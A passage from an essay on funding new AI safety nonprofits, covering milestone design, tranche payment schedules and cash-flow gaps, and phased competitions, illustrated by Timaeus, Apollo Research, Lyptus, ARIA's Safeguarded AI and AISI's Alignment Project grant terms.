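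Progress outside an organization can also make its milestones easier to meet. Resolution argues that coding agents have improved so quickly since late 2025 that automated experiments are now feasible, and warns that this makes it important to tell apparent progress from real progress. Automation helps weak teams as well as good ones, and a completed experiment is weaker evidence of a team's quality if almost anyone can produce one in a week. A funder that set its pass rates in 2024 should assume that the rate for poor organizations has gone up.

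### Milestones for three imagined organizations

Here is how a funder might apply all this to three new organizations, each with a 12-month grant and a review halfway through.

| Organization | By month 6 | By month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability group, looking for hidden triggers in models | It has tried three detection methods on a small open model against a simple baseline and dropped at least one for written reasons. An outsider has rerun one experiment. | Its best method beats a freshly run baseline on triggers that another team planted in a larger model, or a report explains why it can't. |
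| Independent evaluator, testing for deception | It has working tests for three public models and a list of designs that failed. An outside researcher has tried to fool the tests. | A company or government names a decision that the results informed. If nobody grants access, an outside panel judges the tests. |
| Theory group | Two outside specialists consider its definitions and problem statement worth working on. | It has a theorem, a counterexample or a written case for abandoning its main approach, and a specialist has checked it. |

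None of these milestones requires a positive result, but all of them need a competent outsider for a few days, which the funder should pay for. The interpretability group and the theory group can each pass with a negative result, as long as someone else can follow the reasons. The evaluator has another way to pass because companies control access to their models.

### How Timaeus's plans changed

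Two real proposals from the same group offer a comparison for the interpretability milestones. In 2023 the team that became Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for six months of funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, particularly during abrupt changes (phase transitions). The team named specific analyses and treated papers as its unit of work, but was less clear about what would count as failure. It promised "a clear idea" of whether the approach was viable, but also said it expected the answer to be yes.

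The later update went through the main research promises one at a time. Hoogland (2026), a co-founder, linked a paper for each of the two named analyses, said that one promised classification had yet to be done, and called the project a major success. The update was better than most, but the team had judged its own work, and its list of results left out the confidential risk assessment it had also promised. An outside rerun of one analysis would have given the donors firmer evidence.

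The second proposal, from 2024, asked for $670,000 over eight months for four projects. Donors on Manifund gave $80,680, about 12% of that. Timaeus chose to start with the last project on its list, a new kind of safety test based on understanding a model's internals, and expected to finish by March 2025. It never published that work as planned, because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas and the project had lost value. Some of what remained went into a different paper. Timaeus didn't build the backdoor detector it had proposed, but someone else completed a similar project using a closely related technique. It dropped a study of many-shot jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules by filling the prompt with examples) and looked at related questions in other work. The remaining project, on why training might favour deceptive behaviour, became a position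 paper and an ongoing line of work.

On a strict reading, Timaeus delivered at most one of its four projects, and a funder who had tied a tranche to the other three would have stopped paying. Other funders gave it money, including grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, before the merger with Resolution. This doesn't prove that the strict reading would have been a mistake, since the team never had most of the money it asked for, and later grants only show what funders thought. But two of the projects became much less useful because of what others did. The milestones in the worked example would have suited this situation better, because the group can meet them by learning whether a method detects hidden triggers, even if someone else finds out first.

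Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR AI and advised Timaeus informally, commented on the 2024 proposal that he hadn't studied the research in depth and was somewhat sceptical of this type of theory, but expected the team to notice a dead end and move on. A list of conference submissions couldn't have tested that prediction about the team's judgement.

### Two evaluators

Apollo made promises that were easier to check than most. In 2023, it said on Manifund that it intended to publish several conceptual pieces by early August, show results from its interpretability and evaluation work by the end of September, and bring in new researchers by early Q4. It also thought it would probably have 15 to 30 staff by the following June if it had the money.

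Apollo Research had 15 staff by its first anniversary in May 2024, up from seven about eight months earlier. It could not have published its interpretability results by September 2023, because it was keeping that work private at the time. A second project, which aimed to show how training could make a model deceptive, was far too large, and Apollo cut it to a small part of the original question. A strict funder might therefore have seen a missed deadline and two struggling projects at month six, but would have seen a government contract and work for OpenAI at month 12. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records about $1.5 million for the launch, and its *Apollo Research General Support* records a further $2.2 million.

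Apollo's updates on Manifund are much less detailed than its promises. It posted a link to its first-year review and then closed the project late, having forgotten about it "for a long time." The updates themselves don't attribute any work to the three hires that donors paid for. In 2023, Marcus Abramovitch, another of the regrantors, offered to bet that Apollo would beat most grants per dollar after 18 months to two years, but conceded that the bet would be very hard to settle. The funder of the imagined evaluator would face the same difficulty unless it wrote down in advance what would count as success.

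Lyptus Research, a new evaluator in Sydney, grew out of a $32,000 grant that its founder, Sean Peters, received in September 2025 for a three-month move into safety research. Peters had said beforehand, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, that failure would mean producing no useful research or code and making no real connection with the community, in which case he would go back to software engineering. A second grant of $41,000 came in January 2026, for research on AI hacking ability. In April the group published its first major study, and a regrantor gave it another $150,000.

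Those three grants worked much like stages, although nobody had agreed on them in advance. The regrantor, Joel Becker, works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities by how long the tasks an AI can do would take a person. Lyptus had extended METR's method to hacking, so Becker was well placed to judge the research, and he also drew heavily on colleagues' views. But people who share a method may judge it less critically than others would. The arrangement also left Lyptus without financial reserves. In its appeal for the last grant, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* (2026), Lyptus Research told donors that it had run out of money.

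### Theory groups

Promises in theoretical work tend to be vaguer. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations, said at its launch that it expected significant progress on ambitious alignment within "months to years." A funder couldn't attach a payment to that. (Vagueness isn't special to theory. In a profile from the incubator Catalyze Impact, a new team building research software said it aimed to significantly accelerate alignment research over the next year.)

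The Dovetail report says new people took about three months to get up to speed, so a theorem by month six would be a lot to expect from a group that is also hiring. The founder encouraged fellows to write explainers of existing research in the meantime, because writing one exposes the limits of the author's understanding. Explainers are a good exercise, but they would make a poor milestone because, by the founder's account, the ability to explain research is barely correlated with the ability to do it, so poor theorists might pass as often as good ones.

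Asking specialists about definitions and problem statements is less tidy, and two specialists may disagree. Still, Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it reports that AI models have recently made progress on research problems that were already clearly stated. If proofs become easy to produce, a theorem at month 12 will be weaker evidence of a good group, and a well-chosen question will be stronger evidence. The specialist should also look at the assumptions, because a mediocre group could produce a correct proof from convenient ones. Resolution aims to prove that certain training methods would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, but it predicts that those proofs will rest on conditions that real neural networks don't strictly meet.

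### Who sets milestones, and when to rewrite them

ARIA asked applicants to propose technical milestones, which its programme team would then refine and finalize with the winner at the start of the project. This division of work is sensible because the founders know what is possible in six months, while the funder has seen other teams and can guess how many weak ones would meet a given milestone. A funder writing the milestones alone would probably pick things it knew how to count, and founders writing them alone would have a strong incentive to choose something they had nearly finished. A researcher with no stake in the grant could also check each milestone by trying to describe how a weak team would meet it.

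Some funders would rather skip milestones. Manifund advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects," and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction. If a funder's confidence rests on the founders, a detailed list of outputs tests the wrong thing. But the funder could be wrong about the founders, and how they choose between hypotheses is some of the earliest evidence it will get. One or two milestones about the founders' judgement would suit this approach better than a dozen about output.

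Even good milestones go out of date, so the agreement should say when the funder and the grantee may rewrite them. Another group may publish the same result first, or a new model may meet the target without any help. A company may withdraw access. A team may raise much less money than it planned, as Timaeus did, or its first experiments may point to a better question. Lateness alone may justify moving the date, but not changing the milestone.

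When a team asks to change a milestone matters more than why. A request at month three, before the team has results, gives the funder useful information, but if the team asks the day before the review, the funder can't tell a change of plan from an excuse. It would help to set a fixed date for proposing changes and to keep the original wording next to the new wording, so that a reviewer can see how the plan changed. Manifund's standard grant letter leaves more to Manifund's discretion. Manifund may ask for a progress report every six months, and it can withhold money if a grantee spends it on another purpose. Under terms like these, a research group can change its methods freely as long as the purpose stays the same. But it has to judge for itself when a new direction has become a new purpose, and it would be wise to ask before spending the money.

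## Paying in tranches and keeping the organization solvent

An organization can meet every milestone and still close because the grant money arrives after wages are due. This risk depends on the payment schedule, which sets how much the funder pays, when, and on what conditions.

### Four choices in a payment schedule

The first tranche has to last until the organization has produced something and the funder has had time to judge it. New organizations also have one-off costs, such as recruitment and deposits, and they rarely have savings. The group in the earlier $1 million example could survive only a two-month delay.

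Shorter intervals between payments leave less of the funder's money at risk, but each payment takes work. If claiming a payment takes a founder two days, monthly claims take 24 working days a year and quarterly claims take eight.

The funder must also choose what triggers a payment. A date is the simplest trigger, and founders can plan around it. With a spending trigger, the funder pays again once the grantee has spent, say, 75% of what it received. This suits new organizations that hire more slowly than planned, because the payments slow down too. But the threshold has to be well below 100%, or the account will be empty while the funder processes the next payment. Paying when the grantee reaches a milestone gives the funder the most control, but it leaves founders the least certain about their funding.

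The funder can pay in advance or in arrears. Paying in arrears protects the funder best, because it never has to recover misspent money from a grantee that may have none left. Under the UK government's *Guidance for General Grants* (2025), departments avoid paying any part of a grant up front unless they can fully justify it and get formal approval. Where possible, they release each payment after checking reports on delivery and spending. The guidance covers many kinds of public grants, and departments can deviate from it if they record their reasons.

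### The Alignment Project's agreement

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under human control. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads it, with other governments, companies and foundations. In the first round, the funders awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications are closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

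The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, has published its standard agreement for the projects it pays for. The fund supports research projects in general, at universities, nonprofits and companies, so the terms aren't tailored to seed grants. A new nonprofit that won a DSIT award would still have had to accept them, because AISI's *How to apply* describes them as standard and non-negotiable. Other funders in the coalition may use different terms.

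DSIT's *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement* contains a blank table with a row for each of six monthly instalments and columns for the deliverables, the amount, and the payment date or milestone. The schedule therefore combines all three triggers: the month must have ended, and the grantee must have spent the money and delivered the work.

The grantee does the month's work and pays for it in full. It then submits a claim by the tenth working day of the following month, with receipts or invoices if DSIT asks for them. DSIT checks the claim and pays within 30 days of approving it, but the payment clauses set no deadline for the approval. DSIT may refuse to pay a late or incomplete claim, so a founder who misses the deadline by a day could lose a month's funding.

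AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows one exception, which is that the funders may consider a single payment in advance "in exceptional circumstances," depending on need. They decide case by case and record the decision in the funding agreement. The guidance doesn't give a size for this payment or explain how the grantee would account for it later.

### How the cash gap arises

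A hypothetical charity spends £80,000 a month: £60,000 on six staff, £12,000 on overheads and £8,000 on compute. Its project starts on 1 March.

| Date | Spent so far | Received so far | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-April: claims for March | £120,000 | £0 | £120,000 |
| Mid-May: just before the March payment | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
| Mid-May: just after the March payment | £200,000 | £80,000 | £120,000 |
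| Mid-June: just before the April payment | £280,000 | £80,000 | £200,000 |

The charity needs £200,000 of its own money to pay these costs up front, even though the grant will eventually cover all of them. After the first payment, the gap still moves between £120,000 and £200,000 for as long as the work continues.

The table assumes even spending and instant approval. If the charity paid all its bills at the end of each month, the largest gap would be £160,000. In the other direction, each week that DSIT took to approve a claim would add about £18,000. The general rule is:

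**Cash needed = monthly spending × (claim period + time to submit + time to approve + time to pay)**

Here the times add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 2.5 months. The founders control only the time to submit. Claims are due by the tenth working day, but a charity with its receipts in order could claim in the first days of April and save most of two weeks, worth nearly £40,000.

An advance payment may delay the charity's largest cash gap without reducing it. If the charity receives £80,000 on 1 March as a float and repays it at the end of the project, its largest gap falls to £120,000. But if the £80,000 replaces the March claim, the charity receives nothing more until the April payment in mid-June. By then it has spent £280,000 and received £80,000, so the gap is £200,000 again, a month later than before. Founders offered an advance should ask which arrangement the funder means.

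A university can cover a gap of this size because it has income from students and many other grants. One with an income of £500 million a year takes in £200,000 every three and a half hours. It also has a finance office that routinely submits claims, whereas a new charity's finance team may be one of its founders. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers to applicants, encourages recipients to check the payment terms with their institution's finance team.

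A new charity would also struggle to find the £200,000 elsewhere. A bank has little reason to lend to an organization with no assets or history, and the charity would need DSIT's consent under the agreement to borrow in connection with the grant. Another funder might help, but the charity must tell DSIT about any outside contribution to the project's costs, and DSIT may refuse to let it accept the money.

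The charity also can't easily save the money from the grant. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes contingency costs and the costs of setting up a new entity. It does let grantees claim 20% of labour costs as overhead without further paperwork, which is £12,000 a month here. The charity would need that allowance for costs such as rent and an accountant, but even if it saved all of it for six months, it would have £72,000, barely a third of the gap.

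A grantee that can't pay its debts as they fall due is in default under the agreement, and DSIT can then suspend payments. A charity that runs short of cash because it is waiting for DSIT's money could therefore give DSIT grounds to withhold that money.

A larger organization could avoid the problem by holding the grant. AISI says it may match independent researchers with a host that receives and manages the money. A host with reserves could pay the wages each month and wait for DSIT to reimburse it, as a fiscal sponsor might. But the host would bear the risk that DSIT rejects a claim, and would probably want a fee or some say over spending in return.

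### What AISI changed in its Challenge Fund

AISI's other grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025 with harsher terms, under which successful applicants would be paid only after completing their projects. Three months later, after feedback from potential applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. It said the change would ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organizations, and let a wider range of teams take part.

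The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Under the original terms, a six-month project that costs £30,000 a month would have needed £180,000 of the grantee's own money. If AISI follows the claims timetable in DSIT's agreement, the new terms reduce that to £75,000, which a charity with no savings still can't find. AISI's *Grants* page now mentions that a single advance payment may be possible in exceptional circumstances, as with the Alignment Project.

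AISI made the change in response to what applicants had told it, which is evidence from within AI safety that payment timing can put applicants off. But AISI didn't say in its announcement how many groups had objected to the old terms, or whether any were new organizations.

### What tranches do to hiring

A founder can safely promise a salary only for as long as the organization has money to pay it. If the funder pays for six months at a time and each later tranche depends on a milestone, the organization starts with six months of runway. Apollo Research estimated that hiring takes about three months, so if recruitment began on the first day, a new researcher would arrive with about three months of guaranteed salary.

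The notice period shortens this further. If the researcher's contract gives two months' notice, a founder who wants to be certain of paying it has to give notice at month four, before knowing whether the organization will meet its milestone at month six. Most founders would take the risk and keep the researcher on. But the researcher then shares that risk, and a candidate with other offers will probably ask about it.

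The cost to a researcher of leaving a secure job can be large. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the second tranche never comes, and that the researcher would then need four months to find another job. At £10,000 a month, the expected loss is £10,000. The founder could offer higher pay to make up for it, or promise four months' wages if the money stops. The promise would also cost £10,000 on average, but the charity would need £40,000 in reserve for the researcher to believe it.

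Payment in arrears causes a different hiring problem, because growth uses up cash. Each researcher who costs £10,000 a month adds £25,000 to the cash gap before the first reimbursement arrives. An organization that hires four people on schedule needs another £100,000 for their wages alone, so it could be more likely to run out of money than one that is struggling to recruit.

The agreement also makes early hiring risky. DSIT won't normally cover liabilities from before the grant starts, so a founder who signs an offer letter before then may have to pay the resulting costs themselves. And because DSIT can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, a cautious founder would count on only about six weeks of future funding, even if the schedule lists six months of payments.

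Applicants raised the hiring problem at AISI's webinar in August 2025. One pointed out that projects were due to start within two weeks of a funding decision, which left no time for recruitment, and that any delay would take time away from the project. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans, and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire. It was also willing to consider later start dates.

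This gives founders more time to hire, but it doesn't make the job more secure. AISI recommends that projects it funds directly last four to six months. Few people would leave a permanent job for such a short project unless the organization had other money to keep them on. The applicants' questions, like Apollo's warning about recruiting senior staff on a short runway, show what people feared, but not how many candidates turned down a job because of the payment terms.

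### Four remedies and the control they give up

The table shows how different terms would affect the charity that spends £80,000 a month, if the grant were £960,000 over 12 months and the funder took as long to pay as before.

| Payment terms | Cash the charity must find | Most the funder pays ahead of the work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly in arrears | £200,000 | £0 |
| Quarterly in arrears | £360,000 | £0 |
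| Monthly in arrears, with a £200,000 float | £0 | £200,000 |
| Six months on signing, then quarterly | £0 | £480,000 |
| 80% on signing, 20% after a final review | £192,000 | £768,000 |

A large first tranche is the simplest remedy, but the last row shows that it can still leave a large shortfall at the end. Lambeth Council's *Essential information* for organizations it funds describes this split, with 80% paid as soon as possible and the rest after a review at the end. (This is local government funding, not AI safety.) The imagined charity could cover its costs for nine months but would then have to find £192,000 to finish the work, nearly as much as under monthly arrears. Any final payment a funder holds back should be small enough for the grantee to do without for a while.

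A large first tranche also makes the option to stop less valuable. In the worked example from venture capital, a funder with a sharp milestone and V = 4 gains 0.15 by paying a quarter of the money first. If it pays half first, it loses 0.02, because it has less money left to withhold. This comparison slightly understates the value of the larger tranche, which lasts longer and lets the funder judge more work before deciding. If the later review passed 90% of good organizations and 10% of poor ones, the funder would gain 0.09.

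The funder could instead pay one period ahead. In the fourth row of the table, it pays for two quarters on signing. After it approves the report on the first quarter, it pays for the third, and so on. The charity always has at least six weeks of cash left when a payment arrives, and if the funder decides to stop, that cash also pays for an orderly closure. However, the funder can no longer refuse a cost before paying it, so if it finds misspent money, it has to deduct the amount from a later payment or ask for it back.

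Public funders outside AI safety make some allowances of this kind. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* rules out paying grants before the recipient needs the money, but accepts that paying in advance may be appropriate for voluntary bodies. Local Energy Scotland, in advice on grants to community groups, suggests that funders may pay for salaries up front because few groups have the cash to spend first and claim later. For large purchases such as a minibus, it suggests that paying on receipt of invoices may be wiser.

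The same split could work for a safety organization. If the funder paid the imagined charity's wages in advance and everything else in arrears, the cash gap would fall from £200,000 to £50,000. The funder would still see an invoice before paying for compute, but it would take its risk on wages, which are the hardest cost to recover once staff have received them.

A reserve for wages and notice can address job security. Two months' pay for the six staff comes to £120,000, an eighth of the grant. The charity can hold this money in a separate account, or the funder can promise in writing to pay it if a tranche is withheld. A written promise ties up money only if the funder withholds a tranche. Either way, the founder can tell a candidate that the job comes with two months' notice even if the charity misses the milestone. Holding such a reserve would be difficult under DSIT's terms, because the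 charity needs consent to keep unspent money at the end of the government's financial year, and DSIT doesn't pay the costs of ending staff contracts.

With a reserve, the funder saves less when it stops funding an organization. In the worked example, 68 of every 100 organizations fail the sharp milestone. If each of them received another $100,000 to pay its staff, the funder's gain would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08. But in the same example, the funder lost 0.16 when a short runway drove away good organizations' best recruits. The reserve would be worth paying for if it prevented that loss a little over 40% of the time. It shouldn't also cover late payments, because the charity might then have spent it by the time the funding stops.

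The last remedy is to release each tranche by default, so that the funder pays on a fixed date unless it objects in writing beforehand. In the $1 million example, the organization whose tests were three months late would have received its second tranche unless the funder had looked at the delay and decided to withhold the money.

The funder gives up the ability to withhold money by doing nothing. If it is busy or undecided, it pays, so some weak organizations will get another tranche. It may also have to decide earlier. If staff have two months' notice and the next tranche is due at month six, the funder should object by month four, while the organization still has enough cash to pay them through their notice period. It would then be judging four months of work, and if the group took three months to hire, its newest researcher would have been there for one month.

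## Paying several teams to plan before funding one

A payment schedule matters only after the funder has chosen a grantee. In a phased competition, the funder pays several teams to plan before choosing which one to fund.

### How the phases work

The funder picks the teams from brief applications. At the end of the planning period, each team submits a full proposal, and the funder interviews the strongest teams and chooses one winner or none. The large award comes with its own milestones and reports, so the funder can pay it in stages too.

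The planning money should improve the proposals. It may also change who applies, because few people with demanding jobs can design an organization in the evenings.

Suppose a funder has £18 million for one new organization, and each applicant has a 20% chance of being good. The funder could choose an applicant immediately, or pay teams £200,000 each to plan and then review the teams. As in the earlier worked example, a sharp review passes 80% of good teams and 20% of poor ones, and a blurred review passes 60% of good teams and 40% of poor ones. If several teams pass, the funder picks one of them at random. If none passes, it keeps the £18 million. The last column shows how much a good organization's work must be worth for the funder to break even.

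| How the funder chooses | Chance that a good team gets the £18m | Break-even value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picks one applicant straight away | 20% | £90m |
| One team plans, sharp review | 16% | £37m |
| Five teams plan, sharp review | 43% | £38m |
| Five teams plan, blurred review | 26% | £70m |

Having a review at all accounts for most of the fall in the break-even value. Adding the other four teams hardly changes that value, but it makes the funder much more likely to end up with a good organization. A false negative also does less harm, because if the review wrongly rejects one good team, another may pass.

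These figures leave out the cost to teams that plan without funding. They are also based on the assumption that each team's quality is independent of the others'. If all five teams pursue the same unsound research idea, they will all fail, whichever one the funder chooses.

### ARIA's search for a founding team

ARIA tried to create a new nonprofit this way. Its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) opened the search in August 2024 to individuals as well as organizations. The nonprofit would have done the machine learning work, called Technical Area 2 (TA2), in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's plans against a mathematical model of the world, so that operators could use powerful AI in places such as power grids with a numerical guarantee of safety.

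ARIA opened Phase 1 in April 2025 and gave teams four weeks to apply in up to four pages. It offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, for three and a half months. With five teams, the average award would have been £200,000, or about £57,000 a month. Each team's main deliverable was its application for Phase 2.

ARIA would also pay for legal and accounting advice on setting up the organization, which it doesn't normally cover. Teams could have at least two 90-minute meetings with David Dalrymple, the programme director, and Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director. ARIA kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plans with other applicants. Sharing them could have improved every proposal, but the possibility gave a team with an original idea less reason to reveal it early.

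ARIA used phases to let more teams write a thorough proposal and to reduce the risk of the large award. It warned from the start that it might fund nobody in Phase 2.

ARIA opened applications for Phase 2, the single two-year grant of £18 million, on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. It would interview shortlisted teams in November and expected to announce its final choice in December. The winner would report every quarter on its progress and costs.

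Teams could apply for Phase 2 without having won Phase 1 money. This sensibly reduced the risk of rejecting a good team, since four pages are little evidence for judging a founding team. But teams without Phase 1 funding had to do the same planning at their own expense. If five of them had worked as hard as the funded teams, they would have put in another £1 million worth of work, even though at most one team in the competition could win.

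The timetable was also difficult for founders who had no other income. Phase 1 was due to end in September and Phase 2 to start at the beginning of 2026, leaving three months without ARIA funding. Keeping a team going through the gap at the Phase 1 rate would have cost about £170,000, nearly as much as the planning award. A funder could reduce this problem cheaply by supporting only shortlisted teams during the gap. Paying two finalists for November and December would have cost about £230,000, a little over 1% of the large grant.

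### The £3.6 million condition

Phase 2 applicants had to raise £3.6 million from other sources, equal to 20% of ARIA's grant, but those commitments could be conditional on ARIA making its award. Otherwise, ARIA and the other funders might each have waited for the other to commit first. ARIA wanted the additional money to cover organizational costs outside the research, add to the research budget and make the nonprofit less dependent on ARIA.

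£3.6 million was a lot for a new group to raise. At 2025 exchange rates, it was nearly $5 million, more than Open Philanthropy's two early grants to Apollo Research combined. A donor that took two months to decide would have needed a request by the start of August, about halfway through the planning period. Founders would therefore have had to ask for the money before they had finished planning how to use it, which favours those whom donors already know.

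Because only one team could win, a donor could have promised the same £3.6 million to all five without risking paying twice. That would have made the condition easier to meet. However, ARIA would have learned nothing from such a promise about which team was best, and would have learned more from a donor that backed only one.

The requirement applied to only part of Safeguarded AI. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice to applicants, *ARIA* (2025), offered up to 100% of project costs for software work elsewhere in the programme and made outside contributions optional.

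### Why ARIA cancelled the award

ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Over the previous 12 months, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that a dedicated team was therefore worth much less than when the programme began.

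Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA later moved the £18 million to Technical Area 1 (TA1), which builds mathematical tools that any sufficiently capable AI system could use.

According to Dalrymple, ARIA stopped because it no longer needed the organization it had asked teams to design, and a better proposal wouldn't have changed that. The decision wasn't a response to a team missing a milestone. The quality of the applicants may still have played some part, since an outstanding proposal might have made it harder to stop. Dalrymple placed the decision close to the application deadline but didn't say whether ARIA had read any proposals by then.

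If ARIA's forecast was right, it had a good reason not to spend two years and £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to provide anyway. But Dalrymple's doubts came from a year of surprising models, and ARIA had invited full proposals about halfway through that year. A funder could limit this kind of waste by reconsidering whether it still wants the organization just before it opens the second phase, when most applicants haven't started writing.

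### What ARIA saved and what the teams lost

ARIA had offered at most £1 million in planning awards when it cancelled, and it still had £18 million to spend elsewhere. The phases saved only part of that £18 million, because ARIA could also have ended a single award early. If it had made one award in July 2025, paid it monthly and kept the right to end it, the new organization would have spent £3.75 million by the end of November, at an even £750,000 a month. Compared with that, the phases saved about £2.75 million, plus the cost of closing the organization. The saving would be smaller if hiring had been slow, as it usually is.

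The phases also spared a larger team from leaving secure jobs for an organization that would have closed within months.

Suppose we add to the table above a 50% chance that progress elsewhere makes the new organization's work worthless before the funder has to choose. If the funder has already committed the £18 million and can't stop, its break-even value doubles from £90 million to £180 million. With five teams planning and a sharp review, the funder is free to cancel, and the break-even value rises only from £38 million to £41 million. Phases are therefore especially useful to a funder that expects to learn a lot about its own priorities before the final choice.

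Much of the risk passes to the teams. In the same example, an average team's chance of winning falls from 17% to under 9%. If the funder knows it may cancel for its own reasons, it should tell applicants roughly how likely that is, because they can't work it out from the published selection criteria.

Phase 1 money covered at least part of a team's planning costs. The founders still lost several months in which they could have started something else, and any donor commitments that depended on ARIA's award lapsed. Teams outside Phase 1 bore the whole cost of their applications.

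It isn't clear who these teams were. At the launch of Phase 2, ARIA said it had funded "a handful of teams." In June 2026, ARIA's programme page listed 22 theory projects and their leaders, but didn't name any team from TA2's Phase 1. Without names, outsiders can't check whether any team went on to found an organization with other money or used its plan for anything.

How useful a team's work was after the cancellation depended on what ARIA had paid the team to do. Safeguarded AI had a second phased call, Technical Area 3 (TA3), for practical uses of the gatekeeper. ARIA also cancelled TA3's planned second phase, but it let every Phase 1 project finish and considered extending a few. One TA3 team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. That work can be useful to drug companies whether or not ARIA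 funds more of it. A TA2 team would have been left with a detailed plan for spending £18 million that it didn't have. It could reuse some of the governance work, and ARIA allowed teams to publish it, but the budget and timetable were of little use to anyone else.

A funder could ask each planning team to produce something that would be useful even if no team is chosen, such as a first experiment or a public set of test problems. Each team would have less time for its proposal, but the funder would see some of its research before choosing.

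### A go/no-go point in the same programme

For two other parts of Safeguarded AI, ARIA instead awarded money for the full project period but set a go/no-go point after 12 months. Technical Area 1.2 (TA1.2) was to build software for storing and checking the programme's mathematical models, and Technical Area 1.3 (TA1.3) was to design ways for people to work with them. In its February 2025 call, ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams across both areas, with projects lasting 27 months in TA1.2 and 30 months in TA1.3.

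At that point, ARIA would judge a TA1.2 team on how thoroughly it had worked out what the software needed to do. A TA1.3 team would have to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. Neither would need a finished product. ARIA said it would change a project's plan where necessary and close the project only if it could find no viable way forward.

All of these teams could pass, because they weren't competing for a single prize. They also had good reason to cooperate, since ARIA expected them to gather requirements from one another and from the rest of the programme. A team that failed would still have had a year of paid work, although its staff would then have faced the job insecurity that conditional tranches create.

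The go/no-go point didn't fully protect teams from changes in ARIA's plans. ARIA's terms allowed it to consider the programme's "evolving priorities" as well as a team's milestones. After TA2 was cancelled, a TA1.2 team's description of what TA2 needed might no longer have been useful, even if it was excellent. The cancellation also disrupted the original plan for judging the work. In the TA2 call, ARIA had scheduled the new nonprofit to approve the other teams' first requirements documents in May 2026, about a month before the go/no-go decisions were due, but by then there was no nonprofit to do it.

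ARIA hasn't reported the results on its programme page. Before the decisions were due, it said that TA1's contracts, funding and objectives were unchanged, and in May 2026 it described TA1 as fully funded. These statements suggest that the teams continued after the change of plan, but they don't show how many passed the review or whether ARIA changed any team's work at the 12-month point.

### Evidence from American energy companies

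ARIA's experience can't show whether planning awards help good teams, because ARIA cancelled before choosing anyone. Better evidence comes from *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), which studied a US Department of Energy programme that gives research grants to small businesses. A Phase 1 grant was about $150,000 and paid for roughly nine months of early testing. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of about $1 million to develop the technology further.

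Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received grants. Howell used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. These companies should be much alike except that some received a grant, so later differences between them are probably due to the money.

A Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and made the company more likely to earn revenue. Phase 2 grants had little measurable effect, apart from a small increase in patenting, even though each cost as much as six or seven Phase 1 grants.

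One reason for the weak Phase 2 result is that many of the most promising companies may not have wanted the second grant, which would have left a weaker pool of applicants. More than a third of Phase 1 winners didn't apply for it, and those that had already raised venture capital were especially likely not to.

The first grant probably helped because companies used the money to build and test prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. Howell found it unlikely that the grant impressed investors as a seal of approval, partly because the officials' rankings did little to predict which companies would do well.

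Under that explanation, Howell's results are weak support for copying ARIA's first phase. The energy companies received money to test a technology, while ARIA's teams received money to write a plan, which resolves less uncertainty than a prototype. The results are better support for paying several teams to run a first experiment.

The Phase 1 result probably applies in part to nonprofit research. A new safety organization also has trouble raising money before it has anything to show, and early results could help it persuade a second donor. But it has few other donors to approach, so those results may bring in less money. Howell's outcome measures also fit poorly, since safety organizations seldom aim for patents or revenue and nonprofits can't raise venture capital. And because her method compares companies near the cutoff, it provides little evidence about the exceptional applicants a safety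 funder may rely on for most of its impact.

It would be riskier to conclude from her Phase 2 result that large follow-on grants are a waste. Strong energy companies could skip Phase 2 because investors or customers would pay for the next stage. A strong safety nonprofit usually has no such alternative, so it is more likely both to apply for the second grant and to close without it.

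## Check-in reviews and the decision to renew or stop

To keep going after its first grant, a new safety nonprofit usually has to persuade the same funder again. It does this through check-in reviews during the grant and a renewal application near the end.

### What happens in a review

A typical review starts with a short report from the grantee on its work and spending. Someone at the funder reads it, asks the founders what has gone wrong and what they plan to do next, and decides whether to change the grant.

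DSIT reviews each grantee every month under its standard agreement for the Alignment Project. The agreement sets performance measures and specifies how and how often each one is checked, and the grantee reports against them. The grantee's day-to-day contact is a grant manager, who in the published template is a research lead at AISI, so the person reading the report probably understands the research. The grantee can make its case during the review. DSIT can then choose one or more of six outcomes, shown here for an imagined evaluator whose tests are late.

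| Outcome | What it could mean for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Continue as planned | Nothing changes, and the tests arrive late |
| Raise or lower the grant | The grant pays for another engineer, or for a smaller study |
| Redefine the performance measures | The evaluator has to test two models instead of three |
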